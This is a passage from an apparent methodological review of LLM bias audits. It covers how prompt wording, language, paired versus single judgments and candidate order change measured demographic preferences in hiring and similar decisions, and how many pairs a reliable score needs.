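In *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024) tested 12 instructions against stereotyping in different prompt formats, using BBQ questions about gender and 12 open models. The formats differed only in how the prompt introduced the task and whether the answer options had capital or lower-case letters. The most helpful instructions often differed between formats. For one model, MPT-7B-instruct, the correlation between the instructions' effects in two formats ranged from −0.55 to +0.67, depending on the formats compared. These models were small and often answered little better than chance, so stronger models may be more consistent.

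Later audits of decisions had less success with instructions than Tamkin and colleagues did. Huijzer and Chen's best instruction, which combined rules about equality, the role of an unbiased expert and step-by-step guidance, cut the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27%. Success is harder to achieve on this measure, because even small reactions to the labels keep the gap above zero. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, a 2026 study of Japanese résumés, found that a fairness instruction failed to remove a preference for women, while deleting the candidate's name removed nearly all of it.

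Describing the model as fair-minded doesn't reliably reduce bias. In the salary audit by Keita and colleagues, the prompts gave the model the role of either a senior expert trained in fairness or an ordinary recruiter with no training in bias. The expert's gender gap favoured men with all five models, and it was larger than the recruiter's with some models and smaller with others.

### When the wording changes the question

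The largest reported changes occur when the new wording draws attention to gender. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) asked six open models about people with physical attributes such as a moustache or long hair, and recorded which pronouns the models were more likely to use. They varied whether the prompt gave an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. For example, one prompt asked which word came to mind, and another asked which "gendered pronoun" did.

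The change is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares of "he", "she" and "they". If the shares go from 70%, 20% and 10% to 30%, 20% and 50%, the change is (0.4 + 0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. For most models the average change was about 0.5, and mentioning gender usually had more effect than adding an instruction. The shares consistently shifted away from "he" and towards "they".

This is a real effect of wording, but we can infer little from it about a mean-difference score, because the models chose pronouns and words and made no decisions about applicants. Asking for a gendered pronoun is also a different task from asking for any word. The paper's multiple-choice templates offer "He" and "She" when the prompt doesn't mention gender, and "He" and "They" when it does. If the researchers used the templates as printed, some of the shift towards "they" in that format came from the change in options.

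Gao and Kreiss then repeated a published test with questions about whether women or men prefer certain subjects of study. They put the words "Gender Bias Test:" in front of each question and changed nothing else. They used models from Google's older Flan-T5 family, which was not among the six in the main experiment. A positive score means that the answers fit the stereotype.

| Model | Score, original | Score, with the added words | Entropy, original | Entropy, with the added words |
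|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-base | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Flan-T5-large | 0.42 | −0.10 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.35 |

Three of the scores shrank and one changed sign. Entropy fell for all four models, which suggests that the added words pushed them towards a single answer rather than making them fairer. Entropy is high when a model divides its answers evenly between the two options, and low when it nearly always gives the same one. A model that answers "women" for every subject scores near zero because it no longer distinguishes between subjects, even though it isn't even-handed.

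Mirroring a question can also reverse the sign of the score in recent models. In *BiasLab*, Guey and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, whether they agreed that male managers tend to be more effective than female managers, and separately whether they agreed with the reverse. Scores run from −2, which favours women, to +2, which favours men. GPT-5.2 scored −2.00 on the first statement and +0.98 on the second, for an average of −0.51. Eight of the other nine models also scored negative on the first and positive on the second.

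The researchers describe the positive scores as partial endorsement of the claim about women, but under their own scoring rule a positive score on the second statement means the model disagreed with it. Most of the models rejected both generalisations, and rejected the one favouring men more strongly. An auditor who used only one of the statements would have mistaken much of this general reluctance for a preference between the sexes. An audit of decisions can guard against this by asking sometimes whether to accept the applicant and sometimes whether to reject them, as Lim and colleagues do with their negatively worded questions.

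### When only the noise changes

Hida and colleagues compared nine formats of the same BBQ questions. Their bias score runs from −100 to +100, and a positive value means that the answers lean towards the stereotype. Across formats, a model's highest and lowest scores differed by 4.6 to 12.1 points on questions whose context was too vague to support an answer, and by 12.7 to 34.1 points on questions whose context supplied the answer.

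The smaller differences could be noise. If a model picked one of the three answers at random, independently for each format, its score on the 1,008 vague questions would have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, and the highest of nine scores would on average be 7.6 points above the lowest. Seven of the 12 models varied less than that. For the clear questions, the same calculation gives about 8.8 points, and all 12 models varied more. The format therefore did affect the bias scores, but the evidence is much better for the clear questions than for the vague ones.

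Noise also makes it hard to rank models. On the vague questions, the correlation between the 12 models' bias scores in two formats ranged from −0.18 to 0.77. It was higher when the prompt included worked examples, from 0.33 to 0.95. A claim that one model is less biased than another therefore needs evidence from more than one format, especially when both scores are close to zero.

### Changing the language

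Translation is a more drastic rewording, yet most scores keep their sign. In Huijzer and Chen's audit, African-American applicants, women and younger applicants each had a positive score in all eight combinations of model, language and type of cue. Other scores changed sign. When only a name indicated the applicant's background, GPT-4o's score for Dutch applicants relative to European-American ones was +0.134 in English and −0.118 in Dutch. Translation may have changed what the name signalled, because a Dutch name is foreign in an English prompt but ordinary in a Dutch one.

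*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* found the familiar preference for women in five models with Japanese prompts, company settings and résumé formats. BiasLab covers 12 languages and six workplace topics. When Guey and colleagues averaged over their models, the direction of the score didn't reverse in any language on any topic, but the scores for two languages differed by as much as 0.84 on a scale from −2 to +2. These scores measure agreement with general statements, so they don't show how many applicants in each language would get a different decision.

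Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, checked whether scores differ more between languages than between rewordings of the same English sentences. Ten open models compared stereotyped sentences with counter-stereotyped ones, and a score of 0.5 meant no preference. The average was 0.536 in English, 0.528 in Spanish and 0.506 in Hindi. Rewording the English sentences typically moved a model's average by 0.008, as much as the gap between English and Spanish, so that gap could be due to wording alone. The drops for Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than rewording could explain.

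Scores for individual sentences varied far more than the averages. None of the 30 comparisons between original and reworded English showed a reliable shift in the average, but the correlation between a sentence's scores before and after rewording was only 0.48. For translated sentences, it was 0.23. In most of the other languages, the models' preferences were about as strong as in English, with individual scores about as far from 0.5, but they followed the English stereotypes less closely and cancelled out more in the average. Kumar therefore warns against interpreting a lower average in another language as less bias.

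### A wording effect that came from the applications

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found what looked like a large effect of wording in their own data and traced it to a design mistake. They took 12 job applicant profiles from AgentFairBench and 40 names, ten for each of four racial groups. In the main test, five current models rated every profile under every name on a scale of 1 to 5. They then paraphrased the rating instruction in two ways and ran each version on 120 of the 480 profile-name combinations.

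Those 120 combinations were unbalanced because the schedule that matched names to profiles moved through both lists in step, so each profile was paired with names from only some of the groups. For example, an auditor might pair 12 numbered profiles with a list of names that repeats the order White, Black, Hispanic, Asian. If the auditor moves down both lists together and returns to profile 1 after profile 12, profile 1 always gets a White name and profile 2 always gets a Black one, because 12 is a multiple of 4.

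By chance, the profiles given Black names were weaker. In the main test, where every profile appeared under every name, those profiles had an average rating of 2.96, and the profiles given White names averaged 3.39. The table shows this difference separately from the rest of the score. The last two rows show the results of a later run of both paraphrases, in which the researchers used the same quota of each group for every profile.

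| Instruction | Black names | White names | Score | Difference between the profiles | Score minus that difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.20 | 3.15 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| First paraphrase | 3.01 | 3.43 | −0.42 | −0.43 | +0.01 |
| Second paraphrase | 3.05 | 3.48 | −0.43 | −0.44 | +0.01 |
| First paraphrase, balanced | 3.23 | 3.17 | +0.06 | 0.00 | +0.06 |
| Second paraphrase, balanced | 3.27 | 3.24 | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.03 |

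A regression on the first paraphrase alone gave a score of −0.32, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to −0.22. This score equals the raw gap of −0.42 points divided by the ratings' standard deviation of 1.33, which suggests that the regression had not removed the difference between the profiles. The apparent reversal from the original instruction, which had slightly favoured Black applicants, therefore probably came from the analysis. The second paraphrase had practically the same raw gap but a reported score of +0.01, so the contrast between the two paraphrases also came from the analysis.

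When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same profiles, the first paraphrase changed the score by −0.01 and the second by −0.02. In the balanced rerun, the changes were +0.01 and −0.01. They conclude that wording "moves nothing", which is a little too strong, because the intervals around these changes extend to about 0.07 standard deviations on either side and the original score was only +0.04. The data rule out a large effect of these two paraphrases on hiring ratings, but not a change big enough to double the score or reverse its sign.

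Any auditor who saves money by testing new wordings on part of the data can make the same mistake. Keeping matched pairs together prevents it, because each application then appears under both groups with every wording. If that isn't possible, the auditor should check that the two groups' applications had similar average ratings in the full test before comparing wordings.

### Averaging over wordings and reporting the spread

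An employer who will always use the same prompt needs the score for that prompt. An auditor who doesn't know how people will phrase their requests should sample several plausible wordings, run all of them on the same matched pairs, and average the scores. Scores from prompts that tell the model not to discriminate belong in a separate average, because those instructions are meant to change the score.

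Suppose six wordings give scores of +0.12, +0.10, +0.08, +0.06, +0.04 and +0.02. The average is +0.07 and the standard deviation is 0.037. Some of this spread would appear even if wording had no effect, because each score contains sampling error. The auditor can estimate the rest as follows:

variance due to wording ≈ variance of the scores − ½ × (standard error of the difference between two wordings' scores)²

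Scores from the same matched pairs share some of their error, so the standard error has to be estimated from the differences between scores, for example by bootstrapping the pairs. If the standard error is 0.05, the standard deviation due to wording is only about 0.01, and most of the spread is noise. If it is 0.01, the standard deviation due to wording is about 0.037, and wording accounts for nearly all of the spread.

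The auditor can then calculate two intervals. With six wordings, a 95% interval for the average over all similar wordings is

0.07 ± 2.57 × 0.037/√6, or about +0.03 to +0.11

and a 95% interval for the score from one new wording is

0.07 ± 2.57 × 0.037 × √(1 + 1/6), or about −0.03 to +0.17

Both assume that the scores are roughly normally distributed and that the six wordings are a fair sample of what people would write. In this example the model favours the group of interest on average, but a new prompt could still score slightly below zero. BiasLab draws the opening and closing words of its prompts at random and averages over them, so its scores depend less on any one phrase. Publishing a separate score for each wording would also show the spread. Gao and Kreiss recommend reporting the range of scores, but a range tends to widen as the auditor adds wordings, so readers also need to know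 how many were used.

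## Whether judging candidates singly or side by side changes the score

An auditor must also choose whether the model judges the two members of a matched pair separately or side by side. Forced choices tend to give larger scores than separate yes-or-no decisions, but that difference comes from the scale. It is harder to tell whether comparison changes the preference itself, so that the same model favours one group when it judges applicants singly and another when it compares them.

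### The argument that comparison reveals more

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, the published version of their 2024 paper, that relative choices reveal associations that absolute judgments miss. They take the idea from psychologists, who have found that choices between two people reveal such associations better than separate evaluations do. For example, people who sincerely believe in equality may still associate men with science. One possible reason for the finding is that someone evaluating people separately can approve of everyone, but someone filling two different roles must decide who gets the better one.

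GPT-4 appeared to fit this description. It correctly answered that it lacked information on 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions. Bai and colleagues report in the paper's supplement that it also answered yes for 89.2% of White applicants and 90.8% of Black applicants in Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios when the prompts stated race.

The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a relative decision test. In one prompt, the model writes short profiles of Ben and Julia, a young married couple running two workshops, one about weddings and one about management. It then recommends who should lead each workshop. On the researchers' scale from 0 to 1, an average of 0.5 means no bias and a higher average means bias against the marginalised group.

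Across 21 stereotypes, the eight models averaged 0.647, with a 95% interval from 0.636 to 0.659. On the scale from −1 to +1, this is 0.29 against the marginalised group. Model averages ranged from 0.604 for Alpaca-7B to 0.720 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Topic averages ranged from 0.43 for sexual orientation, where the models favoured gay people, to 0.78 for job applicants with Asian accents.

This is strong evidence that the models followed stereotypes when they divided roles between two people, but weaker evidence about equally qualified applicants, because the model writes both profiles and they are not a matched pair. In one published example, Daniel has long corporate experience and Julia is an expert in home management, so the recommendation that Daniel lead the career workshop follows from the profiles. Some of the coding is also debatable. It treats programmer and data analyst as lower-status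 jobs and sales representative as a higher-status one, so a model that recommends programming to an Asian applicant and sales to a White one counts as discriminating. One of the 21 stereotypes is about whether cake gets a more negative advertising theme than fruit or vegetables, rather than about people.

Bai and colleagues tested whether the comparison mattered by having GPT-4 write one profile at a time and answer yes or no to one role. The table shows how often the answer was yes.

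| Person | Unfavourable role | Favourable role |
|---|---|---|
| From a marginalised group | 85% | 97% |
| Not from a marginalised group | 59% | 93% |

Single judgments were less biased on average, as the researchers conclude, but GPT-4 was still 26 percentage points more willing to give the unfavourable role to someone from a marginalised group. Its score of 0.652 in the relative test is only slightly larger, at 0.30 on the scale from −1 to +1. The bias looks small in single judgments mainly because GPT-4 approved almost everyone for favourable roles. The single-judgment prompts also included some comparison, since GPT-4 first had to sort a list of words between Ben and Julia.

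The direction of the difference reversed for one topic. GPT-4 gave the science class to the man 76% of the time when it judged a man and a woman side by side. When it judged candidates singly, it recommended the science class to 91% of women and only 18% of men. This doesn't necessarily show a preference for women in science, because GPT-4 also recommended the humanities class to only 5% of men. Something else in the prompts about men may have lowered both rates.

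Bai and colleagues hypothesize that training may explain why relative decisions are more biased. Developers often train models on human judgments about which of two answers is better, and this might amplify biases that appear in comparisons. The link is indirect, because the people who supply those judgments compare answers rather than job applicants.

### The same requests rated and ranked

The relative decision test changed both the task and the number of people in it. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) used the same requests in both formats. Lukk wrote 75 templates by hand, guided by data from 1.3 million GoFundMe campaigns, and combined each with four racial groups and two genders to produce 600 appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education. Only the claimant's name indicated the group.

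Fourteen models rated the funding priority of each appeal from 1 to 5, one appeal at a time. In other prompts, they ranked two, four or five appeals against each other. The table shows each group's result relative to White claimants, with 95% intervals. A positive number means the models favoured that group over White claimants.

| Group | Rated singly (points) | Ranked side by side (positions) |
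|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (+0.05 to +0.14) | no detectable effect |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (+0.02 to +0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to +0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (+0.005 to +0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

Only Asian claimants had a statistically significant advantage in one format and a significant disadvantage in the other. Both effects are small. An average gain of 0.05 points equals one extra point for one claimant in 20. A gap of 0.067 positions would arise if a White claimant swapped places with an Asian claimant ranked just above in about one ranking in 30.

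Lukk argues that differences in format can explain why earlier audits disagreed about the direction of bias, but the evidence is mixed. Lukk compares the ranking penalties with four earlier audits that found bias against women or minorities. By Lukk's classification, however, all four presented one candidate at a time, the format in which FairFund-Bench found an advantage. Lukk also discusses a 2024 audit by Nghiem and colleagues that found the opposite pattern. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women when choosing from a set of candidates, but gave women lower salaries when considering candidates singly. That audit changed the outcome from hiring to pay as well as changing the format, and Gerszberg and colleagues found that models can favour women for hiring and men for pay even with identical résumés.

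### A test of the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal would occur in other kinds of decisions. They used AgentFairBench's profiles of job candidates, borrowers and emergency patients, with the same 40 names as FairFund-Bench. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in groups of four. The whole study took 40,726 requests.

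Before collecting any data, the researchers chose one main test, whether Black job applicants' advantage over White ones differed between rating applicants singly and ranking them side by side. This difference, an interaction between format and group, was +0.01 standard deviations (95% interval −0.15 to +0.17), where a positive value means that the advantage was larger when the models rated applicants singly. The researchers also compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men, in every format and domain. None of these 36 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

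The main test doesn't rule out the reversal, because its interval includes a reversal as large as the one Lukk reported. It was also a test of Black applicants, whereas Lukk found a ranking penalty for Asian claimants and none for Black ones. For Asian job applicants, the interaction was −0.02, with an even wider interval, from −0.29 to +0.24.

Vohra and Ravikiran later added 12,000 ranked positions in hiring. With these included, Black applicants ranked 0.008 positions better than White applicants, and the data exclude a penalty as large as 0.067. The lending and triage samples were too small to exclude a penalty of that size. The ratings leaned toward Black applicants, as Lukk's did, by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, about half the published advantage. So the results agree fairly well about single ratings but disagree about ranking.

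The treatment of ties may explain some of that disagreement. Lukk's prompt asked for a rank for each claimant without mentioning ties. Lukk excluded tied rankings as invalid and acknowledged that the task left "no legal way to express equal treatment". Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. When four applications were identical except for names from different racial groups, their models tied them every time. The models also tied every group of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so caution about race alone doesn't explain the ties. All the ranking results therefore come from disguised tests, in which the applications also differed in quality.

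The treatment of ties is unlikely to explain the whole penalty. When Lukk counted tied rankings as showing no difference, the penalty for Asian claimants fell only from 0.067 to 0.065 positions. Vohra and Ravikiran recalculated Lukk's penalty as 0.050 positions when the appeals were identical and 0.075 when they differed. If the lack of a tie option had created the penalty by making models separate equal claimants, the penalty should have been larger for identical appeals. Vohra and Ravikiran's models could tie applications, but never did so when the applications differed in quality.

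The charity appeals may affect the result. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's original materials on their five models, Asian claimants again ranked lower, by 0.064 positions, and Black claimants again received higher ratings, by 0.193 points. Both intervals included zero, so these results only weakly support the original finding. The evidence so far for a reversal between formats comes from one benchmark and mainly from one group, and nobody has shown that it occurs in hiring.

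### What happens when the model must choose

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) compared the same choices with and without ties. They wrote 620 résumés for jobs in Sydney and confined any hint of the applicant's background to a short section on community activities and interests. Nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, compared each résumé with a version that lacked this section. The researchers presented every pair in both orders.

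When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models chose a tie at least 94% of the time. When it forbade ties, the models usually picked the résumé listed first, but with both orders combined, they picked the résumé with the extra section more often. Résumés whose extra section had no ethnic hints won 64.8% of these comparisons, and those whose section hinted at a particular group won between 58.8% and 63.4%.

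When the models were forced to choose, they selected résumés with hints of other groups at 0.39 times the rate of résumés with Anglo hints. In a head-to-head contest, that would mean selection rates of 28% and 72%, or a score of −0.44. But when the models rated each résumé on its own, out of 100, the ratings differed from those of the Anglo versions by less than 0.13 points. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious because the gap disappeared once they allowed ties.

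A preference for the first résumé can't produce that ratio if each group comes first equally often, since it would push the two selection rates towards equality. Something in the content must have influenced the choices. It could have been the ethnic hints or unrelated differences in how the sections were worded, which only control edits would reveal. The forced choices also matter in practice, because an employer who tells a model to name one candidate will get the 28:72 split. If the employer accepts ties, most results will be ties, and the employer will need another way to decide.

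*Small Changes, Big Impact* also used both formats and allowed ties in the comparisons. In the single format, the models scored all 41 versions of a résumé separately, and the researchers recorded how often each group included a version with the top score. Overall, the models favoured résumés with hobbies, languages and activities associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, so allowing ties doesn't always remove a preference.

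### Women and men in paired CVs

*The Strange Behavior of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) provides the clearest contrast between formats. It describes the same experiment as *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*. Rozado gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice with the names swapped, so neither gender had the better CVs. All 22 models favoured women, and overall they picked the woman in 56.9% of 30,800 choices across 70 professions, a score of +0.14.

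Rozado then had the models rate each CV on its own from 1 to 10. Women averaged 8.65 and men 8.61, a standardized difference of only 0.09. This small difference may not mean that the models are nearly neutral when they aren't comparing a man with a woman.

However, the same slight preference could produce both results. If Rozado calculated the standardized difference from the differences within pairs, those differences had a standard deviation of about 0.44 points. If the two ratings in a pair were also always either equal or one point apart, then about 80% of pairs had equal ratings, 12% favoured the woman and 8% favoured the man. The woman therefore scored higher in about 60% of the unequal pairs, close to her share of the forced choices. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, but they show that the average ratings may be nearly equal because most pairs tied.

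An auditor can check whether judging candidates side by side changes the score by converting each pair of single ratings to the codes used for paired choices, counting equal ratings as ties, and then comparing the results with side-by-side choices that also allow ties. This would separate the effect of seeing candidates together from the effect of a coarse rating scale.

Rozado also reports that none of the 22 models showed a significant difference in ratings when tested individually. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled result, a t-statistic of 16.14. If every model had contributed equally, the average t-statistic for one model would be about 3.4, which is normally significant. The tests of individual models may have used ratings averaged over many CVs.

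Rozado's January 2026 report on 20 models used only paired choices. In decisions about good outcomes, the preference for women was 56.4% when the documents stated gender and 54.1% when only names indicated it. Ethnicity made very little difference. The models chose White candidates slightly less often than others when the documents stated ethnicity, and about as often when only names indicated it.

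These results limit how far Bai and colleagues' argument extends. As they would expect, comparing candidates side by side produced a clearer gender preference than rating them singly, but the preference was for women, and the comparison revealed no bias against ethnic minorities. A side-by-side test may be more sensitive without being more likely to find the traditional stereotype, especially when the candidates have equally good documents and compete for the same job.

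### The position effect

The order of the candidates can affect the result of a side-by-side test, a problem that single judgments avoid. In Rozado's 2025 experiment, the models chose the first CV 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 chose it significantly more often than the second. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, chose the second more often. In the 2026 report, models chose the first candidate in 57.2% of decisions about good outcomes, but the effect was much weaker or absent for bad ones such as layoffs. An auditor therefore can't assume that a position effect measured on one kind of decision applies to another.

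Suppose a model has no group preference but chooses the first candidate 70% of the time. If the auditor always lists group A first, A wins 70% of the choices and B wins 30%. The score is +0.40, which looks like strong discrimination but comes only from the order. If the auditor presents every pair in both orders, A wins 70% when listed first and 30% when listed second, so the two scores, +0.40 and −0.40, average to 0.

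Rozado's totals show that the order of the candidates can reverse the direction of the score. Women were listed first in half of the prompts, so the two overall percentages give the results for each order. The models chose the woman about 70% of the time when she was listed first and 43% when she was listed second. An auditor who always listed women first would have reported a score of +0.41, and one who always listed men first would have reported −0.13, a preference for men.

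Presenting both orders removes the false preference, but a strong position effect can still hide a real one. Suppose a model would choose the candidate from group A 60% of the time if order had no influence. Its odds of choosing A are 1.5 to 1, and its score is +0.20. Suppose also that a position effect multiplies the odds in favour of whoever comes first. The first column below shows how often the model would choose the first candidate if it had no group preference.

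| Choice of first candidate without a group preference | A wins when first | A wins when second | Score over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 60.0% | +0.20 |
| 70% | 77.8% | 39.1% | +0.17 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 14.3% | +0.07 |
| 99% | 99.3% | 1.5% | +0.01 |

The group preference is equally strong in every row, but the score falls from +0.20 to almost zero in the last row because the order of the candidates decides nearly every choice there. An auditor who reported only that average would conclude that the model was neutral. An employer who listed candidates in random order would see little group bias, though hardly any of the model's choices would depend on merit. The preference could reappear if a new prompt or model version weakened the position effect.

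Reporting the two orders separately shows the problem. If the effects of group and position add up on the log-odds scale, as they do in the table, the auditor can also recover the preference by averaging the log-odds from the two orders. In the third row, the log-odds of choosing A are +2.60 when A comes first and −1.79 when A comes second. The average is +0.41, or a 60% chance of choosing A. This method fails if the model always chooses the first candidate, because the log-odds are then infinite. The auditor would have to use single judgments or find a prompt that reduces the position effect.

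Discarding the pairs in which the choice changed with the order exaggerates the preference. If the two choices are independent, the odds that A rather than B wins both are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, so A wins 69% of the remaining pairs and the score becomes +0.38. It is better to keep the discarded pairs, where the +1 and −1 average to 0, and to report how many there were.

Some researchers randomize the order instead of presenting each pair twice. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), which tests whether models prefer résumé summaries they wrote themselves, does this to avoid duplicate evaluations. Randomizing works well in large samples, but in a small one, chance can put one group first more often. If group A comes first in 55 of 100 pairs and the model chooses the first candidate 70% of the time, the expected score is +0.04 even if the model has no group preference.

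The number of possible orders grows quickly with more than two candidates, but auditors don't need to use them all. Four orders are enough to put each of four groups in every position once: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian; then Black, Hispanic, Asian, White; and so on. Lukk balanced positions this way, as did Vohra and Ravikiran, who found that the applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions in the ranking. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in their rankings, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish which was really larger.

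Labels can have a similar effect. In another version of the 2025 experiment, Rozado replaced every man's name with "Candidate A" and every woman's with "Candidate B". The models chose Candidate A about 52% of the time, so the score showed a slight preference for men even though the names no longer revealed gender. The preference disappeared when Rozado alternated the labels between men and women.

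## How many pairs a reliable score needs

When the models in Rozado's study picked "Candidate A" 52% of the time, the score was 0.04. A model with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time in 100 choices, but almost never in 30,000. The number of pairs an audit needs depends on the size of the difference it is meant to detect and on how much new information each additional answer provides.

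### The standard error of a score

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. Suppose that the group of interest wins a share a of the pairs, the reference group wins a share b, and a share t end in ties. The score is s = a − b. A win or a loss has a squared code of 1 and a tie has a squared code of 0, so the average squared code is a + b, or 1 − t. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

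variance = 1 − t − s²

standard error = √((1 − t − s²) / n)

For 100 pairs with 55 wins, 35 losses and 10 ties, the score is 0.20 and the standard error is √(0.86/100), or 0.093. The 95% interval runs from +0.02 to +0.38, so 100 pairs give only a very rough estimate of the size of the preference.

To plan an audit, the auditor runs the calculation backwards. A score is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true score has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.80 in total. Without ties, the standard error of a small score is about 1/√n, so

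n ≈ (2.80 / true score)²

| Score among untied pairs | Split | Pairs needed, no ties | Pairs needed if 80% tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 60:40 | 196 | 980 |
| 0.10 | 55:45 | 784 | 3,920 |
| 0.05 | 52.5:47.5 | 3,136 | 15,680 |
| 0.02 | 51:49 | 19,600 | 98,000 |

Halving the score that an audit can detect takes four times as many pairs. The last column shows the effect of ties, which dilute a preference. Because a tie doesn't indicate which group the model favours, the auditor still needs 196 untied pairs to detect a 60:40 split, and has to run 980 pairs to get them.

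Ties shrink the standard error, so audits where most pairs tie can detect very small gaps. If 95% of 10,000 pairs tie, 3% favour one group and 2% favour the other, the score is 0.01 and its standard error is 0.002. In a forced choice with the same score and number of pairs, the standard error would be 0.01, and the result could easily be due to chance.

The same formula gives a finished audit's minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true score the audit had an 80% chance of detecting. For Baldwin's audit, with 567 choices by GPT-4, this was about 0.12, or a 56:44 split.

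### Why repeated calls are not independent pairs

The table assumes that the pairs are independent. Repeated calls about the same application are not independent. If a model favours women for a particular mortgage, 100 calls about that mortgage will mostly show the same preference, and they don't measure its bias in parole decisions.

Suppose an auditor takes 70 scenarios, as many as Tamkin and colleagues had templates, and runs 100 paired choices on each. The within-scenario correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in the codes that comes from lasting differences between scenarios. With m calls per scenario, the number of independent calls that would carry the same information is

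effective number = total calls / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the 7,000 calls are worth 7,000/30.7, or about 228.

| Design, with ρ = 0.3 | Total calls | Worth | Detectable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 scenarios, 1 call each | 70 | 70 | 0.33 |
| 70 scenarios, 10 calls each | 700 | 189 | 0.20 |
| 70 scenarios, 100 calls each | 7,000 | 228 | 0.19 |
| 700 scenarios, 10 calls each | 7,000 | 1,892 | 0.06 |
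| 7,000 scenarios, 1 call each | 7,000 | 7,000 | 0.03 |

Going from 10 calls per scenario to 100 costs ten times as much and hardly makes the score more precise. Even an unlimited number of calls on 70 scenarios would give only as much information as 233 independent calls. With 100 calls per scenario, an auditor who treated all 7,000 calls as independent would report a standard error of 0.012 instead of the correct 0.066.

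The standard error is easy to correct if every scenario has the same number of calls. The auditor averages the codes within each scenario and treats the 70 averages as the data. The standard error is then their standard deviation divided by √70. An auditor who bootstraps should resample whole scenarios, with all their calls and rewordings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

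A correlation of 0.3 is plausible, at least for tests of ability. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated both kinds of standard error for MGSM, a test with 250 groups of mathematics questions, each containing the same question in several languages. Allowing for the groups raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 with ten questions to a group. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error. The correlation in a bias audit could be higher or lower, so auditors should estimate it from their own data.

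The 7,000 calls give a more precise score in one case, when an employer will only ever use those 70 scenarios. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published statistical guidance in February 2026, and its announcement, NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed set, differences between scenarios add no uncertainty, so the standard error falls to about 0.01, and a measured score of +0.05 has an interval from +0.03 to +0.07. As an estimate for similar scenarios in general, the same score has an interval from −0.08 to +0.18. Most audits draw conclusions about hiring or lending in general, so they need the wider interval.

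### What more calls can reduce

Scenarios are only one source of variation, and more calls reduce only the variation between runs.

| Source of variation | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | The same prompt gets a yes, then a no | More calls, or reading the model's probabilities |
| Names | Latoya does better than Tameka | More names per group |
| Scenarios | The model favours women for loans but not for parole | More scenarios or applications |
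| Models | One model favours women and another doesn't | More models |

Suppose that scores vary between names within each group with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the auditor uses five names per group. The choice of names alone then gives the difference between the two groups' averages a standard error of 0.05 × √(2/5), or about 0.03. More calls with the same ten names would not reduce this error. The same applies to models. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their pooled estimates describe only the five models they tested.

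A few repeated calls are still worthwhile. In one of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a 198-question test can detect is 13.2 percentage points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. By the same formula, no number of answers would lower it below 6.6 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, studied more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that when both models answered the same questions, variation between runs was usually larger than variation between questions. On one mathematics test, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half the standard error from the runs, equivalent to a ρ below 0.2. These studies compared two models on the same question, whereas a bias audit compares two versions of an application, so the balance between the two sources of variation may differ.

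Auditors can reduce the variation between runs by setting the model's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero, but Miller advises against this unless the model will run that way in practice. If a model picks the woman with a probability of 51% in every pair, its score is +0.02 at the normal temperature. At zero, it always gives its most likely answer, so the score becomes +1. Reading the probabilities directly, as Tamkin and colleagues did, removes the same noise without this distortion. Zero temperature also doesn't guarantee identical answers. Morla and colleagues sent one request three times to a model on their own computer at temperature zero and got two different decisions, which they attribute to how the hardware batches and rounds its calculations.

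Morla and colleagues also simulated how often AgentFairBench's randomization test would detect a disadvantage to one of the benchmark's six groups. They expressed the disadvantage as a multiple of the standard deviation across identical calls.

| Profiles | Calls per version | Power, disadvantage of 0.5 | Power, disadvantage of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 33% | 77% |
| 12 | 3 | 48% | 92% |
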